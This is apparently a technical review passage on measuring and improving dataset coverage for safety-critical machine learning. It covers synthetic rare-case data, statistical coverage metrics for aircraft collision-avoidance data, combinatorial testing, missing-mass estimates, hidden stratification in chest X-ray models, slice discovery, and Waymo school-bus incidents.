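Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, generated video of a rare but real case, trucks hauling large trees whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. They had found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They tuned a video generator on a few real clips, mixed half and half with ordinary driving so that it would keep its general abilities. They then generated 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones. The share of tree-hauling trucks that a detector found rose from 1.0 to 69.7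 percent, while its score on ordinary objects went from 66.7 to 66.8.

That is a huge improvement, from 1 to 69 of the 99 labelled boxes in the test set. But with so few real clips, any real boxes probably come from successive frames of a handful of trucks. If the generator learned from those same clips, the detector may have learned to recognise those particular trucks, which would be a form of data leakage. A fair test needs a truck that the generator has never seen, and finding one could take a long time because they are so rare. The benefit is probably real but smaller than the measured improvement. It also depended on somebody having already noticed the trucks, since varying the street and the weather around a known case does not uncover unknown ones.

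According to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review, some generators steer towards hazardous scenes by maximising a numerical proxy for danger. This can produce scenes that are physically or behaviourally implausible, or many versions of the same few accidents. A model that improves on such scenes may be no safer on the road. According to the review, the field also lacks standard ways to measure realism, coverage of rare cases and the effect on safety.

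### Training on synthetic cases and testing on them

Testing on real images limits the harm from unrealistic training images, because it shows whether the synthetic data helped. Unrealistic test images lack this check, so they can make a weak classifier look safe or lead developers to work on a fault that would never occur with images from real cameras.

The distinction is easy to lose in a loop that uses synthetic data for both purposes. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, start from safety requirements and divide the operational design domain into subgroups, such as pedestrians at a certain distance in the rain. They generate synthetic test images for each subgroup $o$ and require that

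$$P(s \ge \tau \mid o) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $s$ is the model's performance, $\tau$ the required level and $1-\alpha$ the required confidence. If a subgroup fails, engineers work out whether the model is clearly weak there or whether they have too few data to tell. For gaps in the training data, they generate more images of the subgroup, add them to the real data, retrain and test again.

This gives synthetic data a clear purpose, because each batch is made to meet a stated requirement. But the paper presents a concept without experiments, and the same pipeline supplies both the test images and the training images. Suppose the generator draws rain as thin white streaks. A detector could learn to ignore white streaks, pass the repeated test and still fail in real rain. Testing on held-back synthetic images would not reveal this problem, because they would contain the same streaks.

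Careful splitting solves only part of the problem. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses generated events in which a hidden pedestrian steps out in front of a car. It divides them by driving log into training, development and sealed test pools, so no scene is in two pools, but all three pools come from the same simulator. The procedure also drops events in which a rule-based expert driver fails to get past the pedestrian within 15 seconds. This is understandable because the expert's plans serve as the training targets, but it may also remove some of the hardest events from the test. *OpenLongTail* (2026) likewise trains driving models on synthetic views of rare events and reports collision rates from a simulator, so neither paper's results measure performance on real roads.

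Synthetic tests are most useful when the detector fails them. If it misses a computer-generated child behind a parked van, developers have a specific situation to stage with a dummy or look for in their archive. A pass is weaker evidence, especially if synthetic and real results have often disagreed on paired scenes of the same kind. A case with no real examples has no such pairs, so even a dozen staged recordings would add a lot of evidence.

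## How is coverage of the operating domain measured?

A dataset built from fleet recordings, staged scenes and simulations can still be incomplete, because it has no examples from parts of the operational design domain (ODD). It can also be unrepresentative, because some conditions appear far more often in it than on the road.

Suppose fog occurs in 1 percent of driving. A test set of 10,000 images with 100 in fog is representative in that respect, but it is incomplete if all 100 show empty motorways, because it has no pedestrians in fog. Developers can close the gap by adding 900 images of pedestrians in fog, but then fog makes up about 9 percent of the data. A dataset can be both representative and complete only if it is large enough to include the rarest combination at its natural rate. If that combination appears in one image in a million, the dataset needs millions of images. Developers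 who can't collect that many need separate test sets for representativeness and completeness, or at least a record of how much they over-sampled each condition.

### Comparing data with expected frequencies

To check representativeness, developers usually take one parameter at a time and divide its range into $k$ bins. Let $p_i$ be the share of operation that falls in bin $i$ according to some target distribution, and $q_i$ the share of the $n$ data points that fall there. Three measures of the mismatch are

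$$\chi^2 = n\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}.$$

The chi-squared test uses $\chi^2$ to calculate how likely such a large mismatch would be if the data were random draws from the target. If the probability is below a chosen level, usually 5 percent, the developer rejects the match. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists this test among the methods it expects developers to use. In *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), EASA and the supplier Collins Aerospace tried it on a model that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings. They compared how long flights spent in each flight regime with the distributions in the ODD, and found that the test could reject data that looked right by eye.

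Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center ran into the same problem on a larger scale in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). They had 1.97 million rows of simulated data for each of two neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. One parameter, the time left until the aircraft are closest, was almost perfectly uniform because the simulator had recorded at a fixed rate as the aircraft approached. The chi-squared test rejected uniformity even for that parameter, for every number of bins they tried.

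The reason is the factor $n$ in $\chi^2$. Suppose the target puts 1 percent of the data in each of 100 bins, but half the bins hold 1.01 percent and the other half 0.99 percent. If the data matched the target perfectly, $\chi^2$ would average 99 and exceed 123 only 5 percent of the time. The mismatch adds about 1 to $\chi^2$ with 10,000 data points, but 197 with 1.97 million, and the test will then almost certainly reject. The rejection is correct, because the test checks whether the data depart from the target at all, and large real datasets nearly always do. But a developer needs to know whether the departure is big enough to matter.

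Cramér's $V$ removes the factor $n$, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't make it grow. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ doesn't grow with $n$ either, but it is much more sensitive to empty bins. If a bin is empty but should hold data under the target distribution, the divergence is infinite. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat each empty bin as if it held one millionth of the data. This floor is arbitrary, and it affects the result. An empty bin that should have held 1 percent of the data adds about 0.09 to the divergence with a floor of one millionth, but about 0.16 with a floor of one billionth.

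They rate both measures on a scale they propose themselves, since EASA sets no numerical limits:

| Rating | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

### Results for the collision-avoidance data

The table shows most of the published results. The last column is a recalculation, for reasons given below.

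| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | Published $V$ | Recalculated $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) | 1.67 (fail) |
| Own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) | 2.35 (fail) |
| Time to closest approach, vertical system | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) | 0.013 (excellent) |
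| Time to closest approach, horizontal system | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) | 0.06 (excellent) |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) | 0.21 (moderate) |
| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) | 2.77 (fail) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) | 5.54 (fail) |

The relative altitude row is the most instructive. The data filled nearly 90 percent of the bins, so a coverage plot would have looked good, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread over 2,800 feet either way. Stefani and colleagues cite the "fail" on one measure and "good" on the other as evidence that the two measures capture different things.

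The disagreement seems to come from an error in calculating $V$. When data and target are close, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is approximately $V^2/2$. For the distance to the other aircraft, the published $V$ implies a divergence of about 0.0002, roughly a hundredth of the 0.024 in the table. Multiplying $V$ by $\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 9.95 for 100 bins, raises the implied divergence to 0.022, and the same correction works for the horizontal system's time to closest approach. The published values therefore appear to have been divided by $\sqrt{k-1}$, a step missing from the paper's formula. The rating scale comes from the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventions for the version without that division. With that version, altitude fails both measures, so they no longer conflict.

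(The bin percentages have a smaller oddity. With 100 bins they should be whole numbers, so the study must have counted filled bins on a different grid from the one it lists.)

Stefani and colleagues' proposed procedure would have stopped before this point, because it requires data in every bin before anyone interprets the divergence, and altitude has empty bins. As with LARD, though, filled bins don't rule out data from outside the ODD. The recorded times to closest approach in the vertical system span 375 percent of the permitted range, because the simulations continued long after the aircraft had passed each other. The analysis ignored the rows outside the range, which is reasonable here, but a developer also has to remove them from any test score.

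### The target is an assumption

All these measures need a target distribution. Stefani and colleagues prefer to take it from real operational data, followed by reference simulations, a physical argument and expert judgement, in that order. If none is available, they mark the parameter as undefined. For the demonstration, they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions because collecting operational data would have taken too long.

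This makes the failures hard to interpret. Real encounters in which a collision is possible tend to involve small altitude differences, so the altitude data may be more realistic than the broad normal curve they failed to match, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. The target for the aircraft's own vertical rate has a similar problem. They justify it by how aircraft usually fly, but from about 30 seconds before closest approach the simulated aircraft were climbing or descending on the system's advice. A distribution taken from ordinary flights doesn't account for the network's inputs depending partly on its own earlier outputs.

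The rating scale is also a convention, with no link to safety. One could instead choose a limit on $V$ from how much the classifier's performance varies. If $e_i$ is the error rate in bin $i$, then

$$\left|\sum_i q_i e_i - \sum_i p_i e_i\right| \le V\,\sigma_e,$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error rates across the bins, weighted by the target. The left side is the difference between the average error rate on the dataset and the one to expect in operation. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, a $V$ of 0.2 keeps the difference within 1 point. That is fine for a classifier that may err in 10 percent of cases. It is far too loose for one that may err in 0.1 percent, even though the scale calls anything just under 0.2 "good".

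Checking parameters one at a time also ignores how they combine. Suppose half of all driving is at night and half is on wet roads. A dataset split equally between dry days and wet nights would match both targets but contain no dry nights.

### Counting cells

To find missing combinations, developers divide all the parameters into bins and combine them into a grid, which splits the ODD into small cells. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, describes the simplest metric as whether each cell contains data, and asks developers to justify the target they set for this metric. The bearing project similarly checked combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, but judged the result by eye.

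Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this into a calculation, using the system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Their April 2026 study starts from five inputs:

| Input | Bins |
|---|---|
| Relative altitude, ±1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate, ±3,200 ft per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate, ±3,200 ft per minute | 32 |
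| Time to closest approach, 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 |

Multiplying the numbers of bins gives 55,296,000 cells. The other aircraft always flew level in the simulations, so its vertical rate needs only one bin. Stefani and colleagues also merge the nine possible values of the previous advisory into one bin because, they argue, this input keeps the advice from flipping back and forth and doesn't describe the encounter. These two changes leave 192,000 cells.

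They then remove combinations that they consider impossible or harmless, using two rules. One is a limit on altitude. With $\tau$ seconds to go, a collision is possible only if the aircraft can close the vertical gap in time, so the relevant altitude difference in feet is at most

$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\; 100+\tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right).$$

At 10 seconds, for example, anything more than about 630 feet away is out of reach. The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together they cut the space by 60.2 percent:

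| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Cells with at least one data point | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

Coverage, the share of remaining cells that contain data, went down because 69 percent of the visited cells were among those removed. The simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure is no criticism of them. The useful output is the list of 74,415 empty cells, because an engineer can translate each one back into altitudes, rates and times and then simulate it. The low figure also shows why measuring coverage one parameter at a time is misleading. In the August study of the same system, which also had 1.97 million rows but used somewhat different ranges, the data filled about 90 percent of the altitude bins.

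Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations. That is convincing for the altitude limit, which holds whatever the aircraft does within its permitted climb rate, but less so for the other rule, which assumes that aircraft moving apart will keep doing so. Suppose a pilot is safely descending below another aircraft with 40 seconds to go. If the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb, there is plenty of time to climb into the other aircraft's path, and a test that skips those cells can't catch the mistake. Judging from the geometry, this rule removes about half of the cells, while the altitude limit removes only about a fifth of the rest. Merging the previous advisories can also hide mistakes, because the network receives the previous advisory as an input and may respond well after one advisory and badly after another.

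Measured coverage also depends on the bin widths. Halving the bin width for all three remaining parameters would produce eight times as many cells, while the same data could reach 100 percent coverage with only a few bins. Stefani and colleagues had a physical reason for their altitude bins of 30 feet, which is a little less than the height of an Airbus A320. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds requirements for a minimum number of tests in each cell and for tests at the boundaries between bins, which make a grid less sensitive to bin width.

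### Pairs instead of full combinations

A grid is manageable with three parameters but not with ten. If a road scene is described by ten parameters, such as weather, lighting and road type, and each has five possible values, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, combinations. Few developers could collect an example of each.

Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software engineering, covers smaller groups of values instead. With ten attributes there are 45 ways to choose two of them, and each choice has $5\times5=25$ pairs of values, so there are only $45\times25=1{,}125$ pairs to cover. Every image covers 45 pairs at once, one for each choice of two attributes. A few dozen well-chosen images are therefore enough to include every pair. For triples the count is $120\times125=15{,}000$, which is still practical for many teams. In general, the coverage of groups of size $t$ is

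$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|},$$

where $U^t$ is the set of all valid groups of $t$ values and $D^t$ the set of those that appear in the dataset.

Combinatorial testing works in software because most failures depend on only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. If a program crashes whenever the language is Turkish and the printer is offline, any test with that pair will reveal the fault. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* uses the method to design image test sets and to find where an existing image dataset lacks data.

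A dataset can have high pair coverage and still lack the pairs that matter most. Suppose each of the ten attributes has one rare value, which appears independently in 1 percent of images. A random set of 10,000 images will contain, on average, one example of each pair of rare values, but will miss about 17 of the 45 such pairs entirely. Its pair coverage will still be about 98.5 percent, so the list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage.

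One example of each combination may not be enough, either. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many software faults are deterministic, so one test with the right combination exposes them. But a learned model adjusts its weights through repeated examples, so a combination that appears only once in the training data may have almost no effect. The researchers therefore count how often each combination appears, not only whether it appears.

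### Hulls, balls and densities

Some measures avoid bins by treating each data point as a position in space. Stefani and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Hirschle and colleagues compared three such measures.

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data. It gives a clear outer boundary, but its volume doesn't measure how well the data fills the inside. The LARD landing cone is defined by six ranges, so 64 images, one at each corner, would give a hull that contains the whole cone, even if the dataset had no ordinary approaches. Adding more images from the cone would not change the score. Hulls also take a lot of computation when there are many parameters.

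Another measure draws a ball around each data point and treats everything inside a ball as covered. The radius is hard to choose because it strongly affects the volume. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies a ball's volume by 64. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, then 10,000 balls of radius 0.1 have a total volume of about 5 percent of the space, while 10,000 balls of radius 0.2 total about 330 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because balls can overlap or extend outside the ODD.

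Hirschle and colleagues prefer kernel density estimation, which spreads each data point into a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. The total is low where data are sparse, and they found that the method works better with many parameters. But the width of the bumps plays the same role as the radius, and wide bumps will hide a narrow gap. It is also unclear how much density is enough. A rare condition should have low density in a representative dataset, so a low value may be correct or a sign of a gap.

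### Weights and gates

All the counts so far treat cells as equally important. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, propose a weighted score together with a separate pass-or-fail condition:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{s} w_s\,\mathbb{I}[n_s\ge m_s]}{\sum_{s} w_s}, \qquad G=\min_{s\in S_{\text{crit}}}\mathbb{I}[n_s\ge m_s].$$

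Here $n_s$ is the number of independent episodes in cell $s$, $m_s$ is the minimum required, and $w_s$ is a weight based on how often the cell occurs and how severe the harm could be. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The gate $G$ is 1 only if every safety-critical cell has enough data, and the developer may not release the dataset until $G = 1$.

The gate is needed because, even in a weighted average, coverage of ordinary cells can offset a missing critical cell. With 200 ordinary cells of weight 1 and a single critical cell of weight 10, a dataset that lacks only the critical cell scores 95 percent. In Yang and colleagues' hypothetical example, a hospital robot must handle a crowded corridor at night with a wet floor and a wheelchair user, and 100,000 runs through empty corridors by day add nothing to the coverage of that cell. They also want developers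 to fix the weights and minimums before seeing any results, and to count repeated trajectories from one run as one piece of evidence. People still have to decide which cells are critical, so the gate doesn't cover dangerous combinations that nobody has recognised.

Every measure of coverage also requires knowing which cell each recording belongs to. The file for a simulated flight already contains its conditions, but someone has to label the conditions in road video. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work for 13 categories of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. People label a small set of scenes, and a vision-language model learns from those labels and labels many more. A small model then learns to predict the labels from features that the car's software has already computed.

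Automatic labels are especially risky for rare cells. Suppose a conflict occurs in 100 of a million scenes, and the labelling model wrongly labels 1 percent of the other scenes as containing it. The cell will appear to hold about 10,000 scenes, nearly all of them mistakes. For a gated cell, a person should check the recordings before anyone counts the cell as full.

### Does higher coverage mean fewer errors?

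Having a data point in a cell doesn't show that the classifier works there. One could fill all 76,416 cells of the collision-avoidance grid without checking a single piece of advice. Stefani and colleagues make this point with an argument from software testing. A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part of the program, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches an output that somebody checks. Having a data point in a cell meets only the first condition. Even if the classifier gives the right answer for that data point, it may be wrong elsewhere in the same cell.

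Coverage could still be a useful warning sign if classifiers make more errors where data are missing. Cody, Lanus and colleagues tested this in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) by training a network on images of upright handwritten digits and evaluating it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map of visual similarity that another network had learned. A test image counted as covered if every pair of its factor values appeared together in at least one training image.

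| Rotation | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Share of images uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 2% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 4% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 17% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% | 21% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 32% |

At every angle the network did much worse on uncovered images, so missing pairs did indicate harder cases. But accuracy on covered images also fell, from 96 percent to 21 percent at 90 degrees, even though the training data contained every pair of values in those images.

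This is because rotation was not one of the factors. If it had been, every rotated image would have counted as uncovered. The similarity map captured some of the effect of rotation. In early experiments without the map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. A coverage score therefore depends on whether the list of factors includes whatever causes the errors, which is the same problem blur and noise posed for the landing cone.

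Cody and colleagues also report that coverage of the whole test set tracks accuracy, but this depends on the direction of the comparison. The share of training pairs missing from the test data rose steadily, from 4 to 28 percent, as accuracy fell. The share of test pairs missing from the training data, the more natural warning sign, stayed between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent. Cody and colleagues present their results as refuting Li and colleagues, who found in 2019 that coverage didn't correlate with errors on natural inputs. But Li and colleagues measured coverage of a network's internal neurons, so both findings could be right.

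The evidence on improving training data is also mixed. In another of Cody and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees beat one trained only at 15 degrees on test images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Its training set had better coverage, but it also had a third more images and included one of the tested angles, so coverage may not explain the improvement. When the researchers mixed 50 or 100 uncovered images into the random samples they used to adapt a network to a new angle, average accuracy went down. Mixing in images from the same regions of the similarity map as the uncovered ones helped.

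*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) reports a more encouraging result. A classifier trained on criminal records did acceptably on a random test set but badly on minority groups with little data. Adding data for the missing combinations improved its performance on those groups. The results may differ partly because this study measured performance on the groups that received more data, while Cody and colleagues measured average performance.

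Lanus and colleagues studied uneven coverage in a pilot with one open dataset and several older learning algorithms. Making some combinations much more common than others sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it, and standard measures of feature importance didn't predict which would happen. Adding more data didn't always remove the effect. After filling an empty cell, a developer should therefore measure its error rate again, on examples the model hasn't trained on, before treating the gap as closed.

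## How are gaps found that nobody listed?

Developers can calculate coverage only over parameters that someone has listed. In Cody and colleagues' digit experiment, nobody had listed rotation, and the network failed on images that counted as covered. To find gaps outside the list, developers can estimate how much is missing from their data, search the classifier's errors for patterns, or study what goes wrong in use.

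### Estimating how much is unseen

Suppose annotators sort 1,000 independent recordings by kind of situation, adding a new kind whenever a recording doesn't fit the existing ones. If 30 kinds have appeared exactly once by the end, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next recording shows a new kind is 30/1,000, or 3 percent. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this estimation problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

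To see why, take one recording out of the collection and ask whether the other 999 include its kind. They don't if its kind appeared exactly once, which is true of 30 recordings in 1,000. More formally, let $p_x$ be the probability of kind $x$, $n$ the number of recordings, $f_1$ the number of kinds seen exactly once and $M_0$ the total probability of the kinds not seen at all. Kind $x$ is absent from all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-p_x)^n$ and appears exactly once with probability $n\,p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$. Summing over all kinds gives

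$$E[M_0]=\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n, \qquad \frac{E[f_1]}{n}=\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}.$$

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent, so $f_1/n$ is slightly too high on average, by at most $1/n$. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) also gives a bias that falls as $1/n$.

The invented domain, where 300 rare conditions each appear in one image out of 10,000, is a good check on the estimate. A random set of 10,000 images would contain exactly one example of about 110 conditions, so the estimate is 1.1 percent. About 110 other conditions would be missing from the set, and their true total probability is also 1.1 percent.

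The estimate needs no list of kinds in advance, but it needs independent recordings. If each event fills ten consecutive video frames and a developer counts frames, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero however much is missing. Developers should count separate events instead. The estimate also applies only to the process that produced the recordings, so recordings saved by fleet triggers or staged by a crew can't be used to estimate what is unseen on ordinary roads.

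Even with good data, 3 percent is a rough figure, because chance alone could easily move the count of 30 by five or six. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that this whole family of results estimates only a total. The missing 3 percent could be 30 kinds that each occur once in 1,000 recordings or 300 kinds that each occur once in 10,000, and the estimate doesn't distinguish harmless kinds from lethal ones. It also depends on annotators recognising a new kind when they see it. If an annotator labels the first electric scooter "pedestrian", the scooter isn't counted in $f_1$.

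### Blind-spot mass

A kind that appears once or twice may be nearly as poorly covered as one that never appears. In April 2026, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the idea to such cases. They define

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x p_x\,\mathbb{I}[N_n(x)<\tau],$$

where $N_n(x)$ is the number of examples of state $x$ in the data and $\tau$ is the minimum number a developer wants. With $\tau=5$, they report a blind-spot mass of 0.949 for motion data from wearable sensors and 0.949 again for hospital admissions. They conclude that about 95 percent of what a deployed system would meet has too little data behind it, and that this is a general property of machine learning.

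Blind-spot mass, like coverage of a grid, depends heavily on how finely one divides the states. The wearable data consist of 1,674 short windows of movement from 12 activities, such as walking and falling, or about 140 per activity. If each activity is one state, the blind-spot mass at $\tau=5$ must be close to zero. Pal and colleagues got 95 percent by also dividing the windows by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, more finely than in their other experiments. In a second set of wearable data, adding tilt and then intensity raised the number of observed states from 14 to 44 to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose too.

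So the match between the two domains is weak evidence of a general law. The hospital states were the first four characters of each patient's main diagnosis code, and there were only 275 admissions. A share of 0.949 means 261 admissions had a code with fewer than five examples. The other 14 can belong to at most two codes. With ten times as many admissions, many of the same codes would pass the threshold, so the figure reflects the small sample more than any property of hospitals.

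Pal and colleagues also didn't use Good-Turing for these results, although they present the measure as a Good-Turing framework. They plugged in observed frequencies for the probabilities $p_x$. A state that never appeared then has probability zero, so at $\tau=1$ the plug-in blind-spot mass is always zero, which defeats the original purpose. At $\tau=5$ the error is small, at most 2 percentage points for the hospital data. Good-Turing estimates the total probability of states seen exactly $k$ times as $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$, where $f_{k+1}$ is the number of states seen $k+1$ times. Adding this up for $k=0$ to 4 gives the share of data in states seen one to five times, while the plug-in method counts only those seen one to four times.

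The bigger problem is that Pal and colleagues don't show that a state with four examples is unsafe. They write overall accuracy as a weighted average of accuracy in well-supported and poorly supported states, and call the result a ceiling. But overall accuracy equals such an average however the data is divided. Poorly supported states limit it only if the classifier does badly in them, and classifiers often generalise from neighbouring states. The measure seems most useful for comparing a dataset before and after a collection campaign, with the states and threshold fixed beforehand. It can also be broken down by state to show where examples are scarce.

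### The chest drains

Errors can reveal a missing parameter more directly. The best-known case is a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

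The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The table gives the AUC and the share of the model's positive reports that were correct. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
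| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

Drains were visible in 80 percent of the positive test images, so the model could do well by recognising the treatment. The patients it served worst were the untreated ones, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. (The AUCs don't quite fit together. If the model's scores for both groups were compared with the same negative images, an 80/20 mix would give 0.91 overall, so the comparisons probably used different negatives.)

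Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a class contains unlabelled subsets and a good average hides poor performance on some of them. They also found it by labelling subsets in advance. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 missed 2 percent of fractures overall but 10 percent of the subtle ones. Labelling in advance finds only the subsets that the person writing the labels thinks of. Reviewing errors depends on somebody noticing a pattern, and a rare subset may produce too few errors to show one.

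Newer models also have the drain problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested models pretrained on large collections of images. Most did well on small pneumothoraces when a chest drain was present. Without a drain, none did better than guessing when researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the model's existing features.

One radiologist had to discover the problem, but researchers can now at least measure it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) uses manual drain labels for 3,709 positive images from the same public collection. The negative images have automatic labels from a network trained on the manual ones, and mistakes in those labels could make the comparison less reliable.

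### How automatic slice discovery works

A slice is a subset of the data that shares a property, such as X-rays without a drain. Slice-discovery methods search for slices with high error rates, and many follow roughly these steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on labelled images that it hasn't trained on, and mark its mistakes.
2. Turn each image into a vector, using the classifier's own internal features or a separate network such as CLIP.
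3. Group images that have similar vectors and similar mistakes.
4. Describe each group in words, often with the help of a language model.
5. Rank the groups and have a person inspect the worst ones.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the X-rays. They clustered the positive images by the model's internal features and compared the cluster that had the highest error rate with the one that had the lowest. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster and 84 percent of those in the low-error one, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method barely separated the subsets they already knew about.

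One reason for such failures is that a network learns during training to ignore differences that don't help it predict the label. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that if the network has learned to discard variation between scanners, clustering its features may not separate the scanners, even where some of that variation still causes errors.

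*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that descriptions from a separate language model may not match the real cause of the errors. Its method works on classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the disease from those concepts. It groups mistakes by the concepts that went wrong, then changes one concept at a time to see which ones define the group. This ties the explanation to the classifier, but it brings back the original problem, because somebody has to list the concepts and the explanation can't include "chest drain" if it isn't listed.

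The ranking also places very small slices lower. This keeps random noise out of the results, but it can push rare hazards down the list, because they normally produce small slices.

Object detectors need a search finer than whole images, because one image can contain both a correct detection and a miss. In *GH-ESD*, a method from Apple (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and suggests more after being given automatic descriptions of sampled images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors are more common among objects that fit it better.

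### How often are the slices real?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on more than 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. For detectors, about seven of the ten examples the method ranked highest for a slice belonged to a slice the researchers had defined (a precision of 0.73, against 0.63 for the best competitor).

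That is a decent result, but the test is easier than the real task. Before scoring the methods, Zhang and colleagues replaced every model error outside the 42 slices with the correct answer. This removed scattered errors that might mislead a search, but also any real weaknesses the experts had overlooked, so the benchmark can't measure how well a method finds such weaknesses. As *HiBug2* (2025) notes, error slices have no ground truth, and researchers mostly build their own tests.

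People often disagree about what a slice contains. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) collected users' descriptions of 60 groups of images, some from two slice-discovery methods and some from a naive baseline. For the two methods, users judged that about 13 of the 20 images they saw matched their own description, which was more than for the baseline. But different users often described the same slice differently, so a developer who collects new data to match one user's description may collect the wrong images.

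Even a group with a clear description may have a high error rate only by chance. Suppose a classifier errs on 10 percent of images, and a search tries 1,000 random groups of 20 images. About 11 of the groups will have an error rate of 30 percent or more by chance, and someone can probably come up with a plausible description for each. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, therefore treats the results of such a search only as candidates. Confirming a candidate requires new images, as with any test condition drawn from a model's errors. For the pneumothorax model, that would mean new untreated cases chosen without looking at the model's answers.

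### From a school bus to a recall

Both methods so far need the data to contain at least a trace of the problem. Operating the system can supply cases that the data lack. For example, US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's driverless taxis have passed such buses. These incidents are unusually well documented because two US agencies have investigated them.

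| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software that changes how the car predicts other road users' intentions |
| 22 September | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes before the stop arm retracts |
| 17 October | The road-safety regulator NHTSA opens an investigation |
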